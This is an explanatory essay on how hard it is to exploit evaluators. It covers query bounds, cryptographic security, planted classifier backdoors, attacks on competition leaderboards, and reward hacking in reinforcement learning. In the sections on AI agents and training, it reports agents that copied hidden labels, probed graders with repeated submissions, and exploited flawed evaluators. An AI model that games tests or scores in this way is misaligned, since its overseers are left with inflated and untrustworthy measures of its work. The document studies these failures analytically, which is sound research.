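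The 10^20 figure assumes a required accuracy of 0.01. Getting within 0.5 of the best score takes only 2^10, or 1,024, queries. When the slope is limited, a tall peak must have a wide base, so a coarse grid of queries will detect it. The bound therefore protects most against exploits that barely raise the score, and much less against those that raise it a lot. It also barely applies to programs, where changing one character can move the score from zero to full marks and no useful slope limit exists.

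Extra structure can remove the exponential growth. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the case where the function is smooth and convex, so it has no false optima. On the order of n√(LR²/ε) queries that return only function values are then enough, where L now limits how quickly the slope changes and R is the distance from the starting point to the solution. For fixed L, R and ε, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of settings.

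### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, shows that all search algorithms that avoid repeats perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to submissions. An algorithm that climbs towards higher scores finds the best submission no sooner, on average, than one that climbs towards lower scores. If this applied to real evaluators, no system would find exploits any faster than by guessing.

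Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the no-free-lunch theorem holds if and only if any two scoring functions that award each score equally often, but to different submissions, are equally probable. Under that condition, the scores a search has already seen don't help it predict which remaining submissions will do well. Real evaluators don't meet this condition, because people build them to check some task and similar programs tend to get similar scores.

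Everitt and colleagues replace the uniform average with one that favours functions a short program could generate. The theorem then fails for large enough search spaces, so some algorithms do better than others. They call this a free lunch but prove that it is limited. The expected number of evaluations still grows in proportion to the number of possible submissions, because needles are simple too. Describing a needle among 30-bit strings takes about 30 bits plus a constant, whereas describing a typical pass-or-fail function on the same strings takes about a billion bits.

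It is hard to judge how much that limit matters in practice. Its constant factor can be tiny, perhaps 2^−100 for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, which would put the bound for a thirty-bit search far below a single query. The paper does establish that knowing an evaluator is simple, or has some structure, isn't enough to determine how hard it is to exploit. For example, a one-line check for a secret password is very simple but may take a very long search to pass.

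### Worst cases and particular exploits

All these lower bounds apply to finding a specified target that is in a hard-to-find position. A designer might prove that finding one particular exploit, such as the table of test answers, takes hundreds of millions of queries. But the system can use any exploit, and the proof doesn't cover those that are easier to find, such as always answering "valid".

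An upper bound on the number of queries, by contrast, needs only one good algorithm. A single exploit that can be found in few queries is enough to show that an evaluator is easy to exploit. Showing that it is hard requires covering every exploit and every search the system might run, which usually means idealising the evaluator until it no longer resembles the real one.

The worst case can also understate how long a given search will take. A low query complexity proves that some algorithm would find the exploit quickly, but a particular AI system may not be running anything like that algorithm. Hill-climbing on Trap, for example, takes much longer than the best search.

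### What the system already knows

Doerr points out that the query complexity of any single scoring function is one, because some algorithm submits that function's best answer first. This includes the evaluator a designer actually uses. Query complexity is therefore informative only when it is defined over a class of functions, which represents all the information the algorithm lacks about the function it is optimizing.

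Withholding knowledge can therefore slow a search enormously. Finding a single target among 1.07 billion submissions takes 537 million queries on average without any knowledge of where it is, but only one with full knowledge.

The same survey gives a formula for partial knowledge. If a system has a list of M submissions and knows that at least one of them is best, it needs at most (M + 1)/2 queries on average. A language model that knows of twenty common weaknesses in test suites, one of which works on this suite, therefore needs at most 10.5 attempts on average, however many programs it could have written. Restricting what the model learns about this evaluator would not remove the list, because it came from training on other people's evaluators.

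In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists proved lower bounds for black-box methods on the main classes of convex problems and found methods that matched them. Interior-point methods then outperformed those methods in both theory and practice. Gasnikov and colleagues explain that the new methods used the internal structure of the problem, which the black-box model rules out. The lower bounds were still true, but they didn't apply to interior-point methods. A safety argument that rests on a query bound can fail in the same way if the system has information that the argument assumes it lacks, even if the system does nothing that looks like cheating.

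*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) proves query bounds that depend on the individual function, for functions of bounded slope. The bounds don't collapse to a single query because the algorithm must certify how far its answer could be from the best. A system that finds an exploit needs no such certificate and can stop as soon as the score is high enough, so it may need far fewer queries than certification requires.

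### Simulating the evaluator

Query complexity falls short as a measure of safety mainly because it doesn't count the computation done between queries. Droste and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called MaxClique. The evaluator holds a network of n points, some pairs of which are linked, and the aim is to find the largest group in which every pair is linked. Each submission is a group of points, and its score is the number of points in the group if every pair is linked and zero otherwise.

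A search can find every link in the network by submitting each pair of points in turn. It can then work out the best group without further queries and submit it. This takes n(n − 1)/2 + 1 queries for n points. For 100 points that is 4,951 queries, although there are about 10^30 possible groups. Working out the best group may take an enormous amount of computation, since MaxClique is NP-hard, but this adds nothing to the query count.

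Counting computation as well as queries helps with MaxClique but not with every such problem. Droste and colleagues mention maximum matching, where the aim is to pair off as many linked points in a network as possible. A search can reconstruct this network with queries too, and an efficient algorithm then solves the matching problem.

A query cap limits the search only if the system cannot simulate the evaluator internally. In the thirty-choice needle example, a system that knows nothing about the evaluator and is capped at ten queries has about a one in 107 million chance of finding the exploit. If the evaluator's code and data leak, and one run takes a millisecond, the system can try combinations on its own copy until one works. This takes about 537 million runs on average, or nine minutes on a thousand processors. The system can then submit the working combination on its first query, so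 the cap doesn't prevent the exploit even though it is still in force.

Hiding the evaluator without capping queries also fails. With partial credit, the system can work out the answer from its scores in a few dozen queries, which is how competitors can recover hidden test labels from a leaderboard. Without partial credit, the search is slow but will eventually succeed. Both measures are needed because secrecy forces the system to search through queries and the cap limits how many it gets.

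How much a system can learn from a capped search depends on the number of possible scores as well as the number of queries. Ten pass-or-fail queries have 1,024 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 versions of the evaluator. Ten whole-number scores from 0 to 30 have about 820 trillion possible outcomes, easily enough to identify one candidate among a billion if the scores are informative. A designer can tighten the limit by allowing fewer queries or reporting coarser scores, but the limit applies only to what the system learns beyond what it knew at the start. If it has already narrowed the evaluator down to a thousand plausible versions, ten well-chosen pass-or-fail queries could in principle identify the right one.

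An imperfect simulation may work nearly as well as a perfect one. Suppose the system has a rough simulation of the evaluator that wrongly accepts one combination in a million but never rejects the winner. Running all 1.07 billion combinations through it leaves a shortlist of about 1,074, and finding the winner among them takes about 540 queries to the real evaluator on average. A coding agent might build such a simulation by writing its own tests from the task description. When the evaluator is a language model, the system may have a simulation from the start, especially if both are versions of the same model.

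These results show what a search could do, but they are not evidence that current AI systems do it. They do show that a budget has to cover computing power, because every simulated evaluation uses it and a cap on queries cannot limit internal search. If a simulated run costs a thousandth as much as a real query, a system with an accurate copy gets a thousand times as many attempts for the same money. A designer who calculates the risk from the number of submissions alone would then underestimate N, the number of attempts, by a factor of a thousand.

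## Cryptography, where infeasible search does count as security

Cryptographers assume that an attacker can run a private copy of the whole system. They still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, under which a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A query cap doesn't meet that standard, because it stops working once the evaluator's code leaks. Cryptographers therefore have to count an attacker's computation as well as its queries. They also accept that a successful attack exists, because anyone could guess the key.

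### Concrete security

A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time t succeeds with probability above ε. This is the probabilistic standard of safety, with t as the budget and ε as the acceptable risk. Success might mean recovering a key or forging a signature. When the attacker only has to guess one hidden bit, such as which of two messages was encrypted, a blind guess is right half the time, so Laud (2008) requires that no attacker in a given class be right with probability above 1/2 + ε.

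Under the older, asymptotic approach, encryption is secure if any efficient attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer, but this doesn't determine how long a key should be. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, compared four definitions of secure encryption that look equivalent under that approach. By calculating how much time and success probability an attacker loses in converting one kind of attack into another, they showed that some definitions are stronger than others. For common ways of encrypting long messages, they also proved limits on an attacker's success and gave attacks that match those limits.

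There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second for a year has about a one in 10^19 chance of finding the right key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys but barely slows legitimate use. AES, the US government's standard cipher since 2001, repeats a scrambling step 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes about 40% more work to use and is 2^128 times harder to guess.

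A gap this large can also offset the problem of shared budgets, which undermined the case for safety when 100,000 customers each bought eight attempts. An attacker who needs to break only one of a million keys, no matter which, has at most a million times the chance of success, which removes about 20 of the 128 bits. The year of guessing then has about a one in ten trillion chance of succeeding.

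These figures cover only guessing. Nobody has proved that a practical cipher or signature scheme resists every efficient attack, and for signature schemes such a proof would settle the P versus NP problem. Cryptographers often rely on a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a well-studied mathematical problem. If experts have failed to solve that problem for decades, an attack on the scheme is unlikely to be easy. AES has no such reduction, and confidence in it comes from 25 years of failed attacks.

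### A classifier with a backdoor for every input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used reductions to build a model that has an exploit for every input, but whose exploits are infeasible to find without a key. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm returns a classifier that performs well on every test the bank can run, but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

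One version uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The firm adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and some unimportant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check returns the answer the firm wants. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual. To use the backdoor, the firm signs the message part and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

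The bank could read all the code, including the public key, and still have no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing the firm use the backdoor on other applications wouldn't help, since a signature on one message is not valid for another.

A bank that reads the code might notice the signature check, but a second version of the backdoor avoids this risk. The firm draws the random first-layer weights of a simple neural network from a distribution that no efficient test can tell apart from the proper one. Adding the key to any input then flips the answer. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, and then use the backdoor too.

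The signature version assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The random-weights version assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of two problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A variant for another type of network assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few variables is hard to detect in noisy data. All of these assumptions are unproven. The theorems are also asymptotic, so they don't show how much computation it would take to find a backdoor in a network of a particular size.

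The same construction would work in an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator for the program-writing service gave full marks to any submission with a valid signature in a comment. An exploit would then exist for every program the service could write. But as long as the service had no access to the signing key, it could read the evaluator's source code and run its own copy a billion times without finding a valid signature. This is a clear counterexample to the argument that a system cannot be safe while it has an exploit.

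Goldwasser and colleagues present their result as a warning, because the same hardness that stops a search from finding the exploit also stops an auditor. They suggest neutralising a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the classifier's answers over many copies of the input with random noise added. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

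### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). By mid-2026 it had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST competition for new standards. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

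Recovering a HAWK key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry of the lattice would reduce this to finding a short vector in a lattice of about half the dimension. They said their result did not affect HAWK at the time. The model found such a symmetry. Two of its agents looked into the idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

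The Hacker News (2026) reports how the estimated work needed to recover a key changed. The figures for the two larger versions are counts of elementary logic operations, while those for the smallest are a more general measure of work.

| Version | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 4.4 trillion times |
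| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 8 × 10^31 times |

The attack halves the size of the hardest lattice problem it has to solve, which lowers the exponents by less than half. The new method breaks HAWK-256, a practice target that the designers published, in under four hours on a 96-core server. The other two versions, which were meant for real use, are still infeasible to break. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years for 2^108 operations. The designers nevertheless withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, because the larger keys needed to restore its strength would have made it uncompetitive.

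The definition of (t, ε)-security covers every possible attacker, but the published estimate of 2^150 covered only the work required by the best known attack. It fell by a factor of trillions without any improvement in computers. Nobody could have told from the estimate that someone could find a better attack for $100,000. Finding a new method can take far less work than running the old one, and cryptographers have no comparable way to estimate how much work finding it will take.

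Failed attempts to discover a method can also be misleading. Anthropic describes a second project, on AES weakened from ten rounds to seven, in which the model's first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it to look for new ideas and not to switch to another cipher. About three days later it found the central idea, and the finished attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. How soon the model gave up in the early runs was a poor guide to what a longer search would find. The attack did not endanger full AES. An 800-fold speedup reduces security by less than ten bits, and even against the weakened version, an attacker needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages.

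More general beliefs about how long search must take changed that autumn. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* covers OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief, proposed in 1999, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind behind two of NIST's new encryption and signature standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that, at the sizes in use, the algorithm would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical.

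IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) adds that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind Goldwasser and colleagues' random-weights backdoor still stands. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) points out that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the schemes built on it, and that cryptographers plan for their algorithms to become obsolete; large margins give them time to replace one.

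### What metric exploits lack

Few metric exploits involve anything like a secret key, and always answering "valid" does not. The table of test references comes closer to having one, since someone could draw the forty references at random. But unlike a signature check, which only accepts or rejects, a score that gives partial credit reveals the references a little at a time.

Metric exploits also have no designed hardness, so a designer has nothing like a key length to increase. Going from forty hidden tests to eighty doubles the length of the lookup table but leaves the constant answer just as easy to find. There is usually no reduction either, because nobody can show that gaming a test suite would require solving a problem that mathematicians have been unable to solve. The designer's only evidence is that searches so far have failed. HAWK had that evidence too, along with a published mathematical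 problem and two years of review by people trying to break it.

Cryptography also benefits from giving the honest user a key that the attacker lacks. With the key, the user can do in a fraction of a second what would take the attacker millions of years. In reward hacking, the same system does the honest work and finds the exploit, with the same knowledge and the same budget, so withholding information may slow down both activities. A budget large enough for a difficult task can also be spent on finding exploits, so limiting it protects the metric only if exploits are much harder to find than honest solutions. For the booking-reference checker, exploits are easier to find than honest solutions.

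Even when the cryptography is strong, an attacker can usually bypass it. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and target the implementation instead. The flaws Claude had earlier found in cryptographic software were programmers' mistakes in using sound algorithms. Similarly, making one metric exploit unreachable leaves the easier ones available.

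### Attackers who weigh the cost

Much everyday security works by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose an exploit is worth $5 to a thief and costs $1 on average to find. If the designer raises that cost to $10, the thief loses $5 on each exploit and has no reason to continue.

A training run with a budget of $1,000 spends all of it, regardless of what an exploit is worth. If finding an exploit costs $10 on average, the run is almost certain to find one. Reducing the chance to 1% would require an average search cost of about $100,000. A search cost above the exploit's value is enough to deter the thief, but stopping the optimizer requires a search cost of about 1/ε times the whole budget, where ε is the acceptable risk. Developers also tend to set larger budgets for harder tasks, where honest solutions are rarer.

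Deterrence therefore doesn't carry over from cryptography to metrics, but (t, ε)-security does, because it limits every attacker with a given computing budget, whatever their motive. To apply it to a training run, a designer would have to set t high enough to cover all of the run's computation.

The contrast between attackers and optimizers has exceptions. Some human attackers, such as intelligence agencies, will spend far more than a thief would. Some AI systems stop before their budget runs out, either because the developer penalises long attempts or because the model predicts that more searching will fail. The model stopped for the second reason in the AES case, but a few sentences from the researcher were enough to restart the search.

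## Competition leaderboards, where attempts are rationed and the answers hidden

Machine-learning competitions have hidden the test answers and limited attempts since at least 2010, when Kaggle, now the most widely used competition platform, began. The organiser publishes a training set with the correct answers, called labels, and a test set without them. Entrants train their models on the first set, submit predicted labels for the second, and see their score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle limits how often they can submit.

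An entrant can climb the leaderboard by building a better model or by using the scores to learn about the hidden labels. The second method raises the score without improving the model on new data. This is called overfitting to the test set, and it can be unintentional, as when an entrant keeps whatever changes happened to score well.

### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the data. Suppose the test set has n yes-or-no labels and the score is the share of them an entrant gets right.

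1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists gave, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt prove that the final list probably beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). They don't give the constant, but a normal approximation does. A random list gets n/2 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The lists in the upper half beat the average by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. A kept list is therefore right on a fraction 1/2 + δ of the questions, where

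δ = √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn).

The attacker keeps about m = k/2 lists. On any one question, the number of kept lists with the right answer averages m/2 + mδ, with a standard deviation of about √m/2. That average is 2δ√m standard deviations above the halfway mark, so the majority is right with probability Φ(2δ√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small x, Φ(x) is about 1/2 + x/√(2π), which makes the gain

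2δ√m/√(2π) = (1/π)√(m/n) = (1/(π√2))√(k/n) ≈ 0.23√(k/n).

With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the kept lists score about 50.4% on average and their majority vote scores about 52.3%, compared with about 51.3% for the best of the 100 lists. If the attacker reverses every answer in the low-scoring lists instead of discarding those lists, the number of useful lists doubles and the majority vote scores about 53.2%. On new questions, all of these submissions would be right half the time.

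The gap between voting and picking the best list widens quickly. With 10,000 random lists, the best one scores about 51.9%, while the majority vote of the kept lists scores about 71%.

Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so the attacker can choose all the random lists in advance. The attack uses only whether each score is above or below 50%, so rounding the scores does little unless it is very coarse. Blum and Hardt's theorem holds even when scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels, and Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places.

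The attack was tested in a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000. A Kaggle-style leaderboard strongly overstated the accuracy of the final submission, which did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the basic version, the organiser sets a margin η in advance. If a submission beats the previous best by more than η, the leaderboard reports its score rounded to a multiple of η. A second version sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

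Among 100 random lists, only about five should beat every list before them, and requiring a margin reduces that number further, so the attacker has a handful of lists to combine instead of fifty. In the simulated competition, the Ladder's scores stayed within the error expected from chance, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it.

The proof works by counting what an entrant could learn. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the leaderboard can report at most about 1/η improvements. The entrant learns only when they happened and how large they were, which leaves relatively few possible histories. A large enough test set will very probably be accurate for every submission the entrant could make in any of them. The resulting error is at most of order

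(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

For 10,000 labels and 100 submissions, this expression is about 0.11, before any constant factor, so the guarantee is weak for a realistic test set. But a million submissions raise it only to about 0.13, because the number of submissions, k, appears inside a logarithm.

The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the ranking hardly changed.

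The simplest way to run the Ladder is to keep a separate record for each team, which assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if an entrant has M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes a test set of order M/ε³, ignoring logarithms. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many labels as one. Blum and Hardt also offer a more conservative version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard and does not need the single-account assumption.

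### How many adaptive queries a test set can answer

The Ladder does not score most submissions. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) studied the case where the organiser must answer every query. Each query is for the share of a population that has some property, such as being a case that a given model gets right. The organiser has only n samples from the population and must answer to within a fixed error.

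If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, plain averages over n samples are accurate for a number of queries that grows almost exponentially with n. This is consistent with the majority-vote attack, in which the random lists all get accurate scores and only the final submission, which is built from those lists, gets a badly wrong one.

When each query can depend on earlier answers, an efficient method that randomises its answers can accurately answer about n² queries using n samples. Hardt and Ullman prove that no efficient method can answer about n³, assuming that one-way functions exist and that the data have enough dimensions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², which nearly matches what the randomised method achieves.

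In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the analyst uses about n² queries to identify one data point in the organiser's hidden sample, then excludes it from later queries and repeats. After about n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole sample and can easily find a query that the organiser will answer wrongly. An organiser who answers this many queries accurately would therefore have to reveal the data.

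For n = 10,000 samples, n² is 100 million, far more submissions than any human competition receives. Reporting plain scores is much less robust, because the majority-vote attack produces a large error once the number of submissions, k, is comparable to n.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle guards against overfitting by splitting the test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for both without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only the public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner.

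*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to measure how much entrants had overfitted. If entrants had been exploiting the public labels, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

They found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap mostly lay between −2 and +2 percentage points, roughly balanced around zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had either a very small test set or a flawed split. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the effect was about one point or less. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance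 would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, while the booking-reference example has forty hidden tests.

The majority-vote formula suggests why it matters how many submissions each team makes. If one attacker had made all 1,785 submissions in the photo competition, a majority vote would have scored about 65% on the 3,600 yes-or-no labels. The average team made nine, enough to gain about one percentage point.

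Yet this is weak evidence that the caps worked. Roelofs and colleagues did not compare capped competitions with uncapped ones, and they question whether limiting reuse of a test set makes results more reliable. Entrants also had good reason not to attack the public leaderboard. A submission fitted to the public labels gains nothing on the private ones, so it would not win the prize, and using several accounts typically breaks the rules. The study shows that ordinary work by people who want a good private score causes little overfitting, but it provides much less evidence about entrants who care only about the public score.

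Some test sets stay in use for much longer than one competition. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest on reasoning puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. But the scores went to many different entrants, and an attacker would need to know the submission behind each score to combine them.

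### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no hidden labels. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model (Bradley–Terry) turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Companies care about their rank, and several made many attempts for each score they published.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies could see their variants' scores and publish only the best. This is best-of-N sampling with the company as the selector, and it inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

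To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, but some of that difference may have been real. In a simulation, picking the best of twenty variants raised the score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points for ten variants.

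LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It puts the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

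LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, since a company can't select a variant for votes that nobody has cast yet. Kaggle's private labels work the same way. But a variant keeps any advantage it gets from appealing to voters in ways that have little to do with quality. According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators regard optimising for millions of people's preferences as a good thing. Whether this is an exploit depends on whether the leaderboard is supposed to measure popularity or something else.

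Singh and colleagues wanted to ban score withdrawals and strictly limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test multiple variants before release. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that under the standard ranking method, a company with a competitive model gains by entering another copy of it, given enough models and votes. In simulations based on Arena's scores, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. If ten companies have equally good models and one enters eleven copies, that company's chance of coming first rises from 10% to 55%.

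Their remedy requires each company to rank its own models, and no model can score higher than one its company ranked above it. It doesn't limit the number of entries, but entering two identical copies gives no advantage over entering one, because the company has to rank them without knowing which will be lucky.

Counting the models a company submits does not detect manipulation through votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that strategic voting can lift a model by up to 20 places in a field of 55, partly through votes on pairs that don't include that model. This took up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total. Combining strategic votes with well-chosen prompts and added copies of other models lifted a model by up to 45 places.

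### AI agents as competitors

AI agents now do the kind of work that Kaggle entrants do, and they can make many more submissions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested Claude-based agents on eight machine-learning tasks using a stricter version of the Ladder, in which an agent learned only whether each submission had beaten its best so far. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

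One-bit answers also make the possible histories easy to count. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh improvement. For 5,000 test examples, the theoretical limit on the gap between measured and true accuracy is 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence that it holds for all seven improvements.

The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the measured result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Both the access and the instructions had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

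In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) left the public labels in the agents' workspace on 34 tasks derived from Kaggle competitions. A simulated user kept asking for a higher public score. Agents exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them, and the more capable agents did so more often. In a separate test, an explicit instruction not to exploit the labels cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%. Unlike a Kaggle entrant, these agents could read the labels and worked for a user who asked only about the public score.

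Agents can also overfit without seeing any labels. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent with a legitimate classifier wrote a loop that submitted different thresholds to the grader, in 128 logged calls, and kept the one that scored best on the hidden test set. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on Kaggle-style tasks in which agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final submission by its true test score instead of the score guiding their search. Part of that gap came from using the same data to search and to choose the final submission.

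The damage varies a lot from problem to problem. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) compares public and private scores for systems that improve programs by repeatedly mutating them and selecting among the results. On one programming problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

### A training run as a single entrant

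A submission cap protects a leaderboard only if each entrant has few submissions and cannot pool them with others. Reinforcement learning pools the feedback from all its rollouts, so a run with a million rollouts scored against the same 10,000 hidden labels resembles one entrant with a million submissions. That is enough for the majority-vote attack to recover nearly every label.

The training algorithm may not need to discover the attack, because it already does something similar. Suppose a model repeatedly answers the same 10,000 questions at random, and the algorithm makes the answers in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Each attempt then slightly changes the probability of the answer it gave to every question, and these changes accumulate in the model. This assumes that the model can adjust each answer separately, which is easiest when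 it sees the same questions many times.

The Ladder would block most of those votes, but reinforcement learning usually needs a score for every attempt. Bertran and colleagues' agents could work with one bit per submission because they started with extensive knowledge of machine learning and chose among sensible strategies.

Private labels also catch only exploits that depend on particular test cases, so always answering "valid" would still score well.

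The biggest difference is that training has no equivalent of Kaggle's prizes, which depend on the private score. A developer can hold back a private test set to check the finished system, but by then training is over.

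## Training experiments that make an exploit rarer or harder to see

Researchers have trained small language models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose evaluators have a known flaw, and measured how quickly the exploit's hit rate rose. Some varied how rare or obscure the exploit was, and others varied how much the model knew about it.

### How training amplifies a rare hit

Most of these experiments use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. The strength of the push, called the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, and a fraction f of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of

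√((1 − f)/f).

In a group of 16 attempts, a lone success has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight attempts succeed, each has an advantage of 1. If all 16 succeed, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on a problem that the model can't otherwise solve. Every attempt at that problem fails, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce until the model finds the exploit. The first attempt that uses it is then the only success in its group.

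On problems that the model sometimes solves, the exploit has to compete with honest solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this competition by treating training as a smooth climb towards higher reward. Let a be the probability that the evaluator accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are exploits. The logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q) then changes at the rate

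a(1 − a)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

H, G and N stand for exploits, correct responses and rejected responses. Each s is the gradient of that group's log-probability, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest.

Moya and colleagues call the part containing q "hack bias". It is never negative, and it grows as exploits become more common, which creates a feedback loop. They call the other part "leakage". Leakage can be negative, but it is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. While exploits are rare, q is close to zero, so whether their share grows depends on leakage.

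If the model chooses between one exploit, one correct answer and one wrong answer, with a separate parameter for each, the formula reduces to a(1 − a)(2q − 1). The exploit's share grows only if q is above one half, meaning the exploit is already more common than the correct answer. An exploit that appears in one attempt in a thousand would lose share to a correct answer that appears in one in five.

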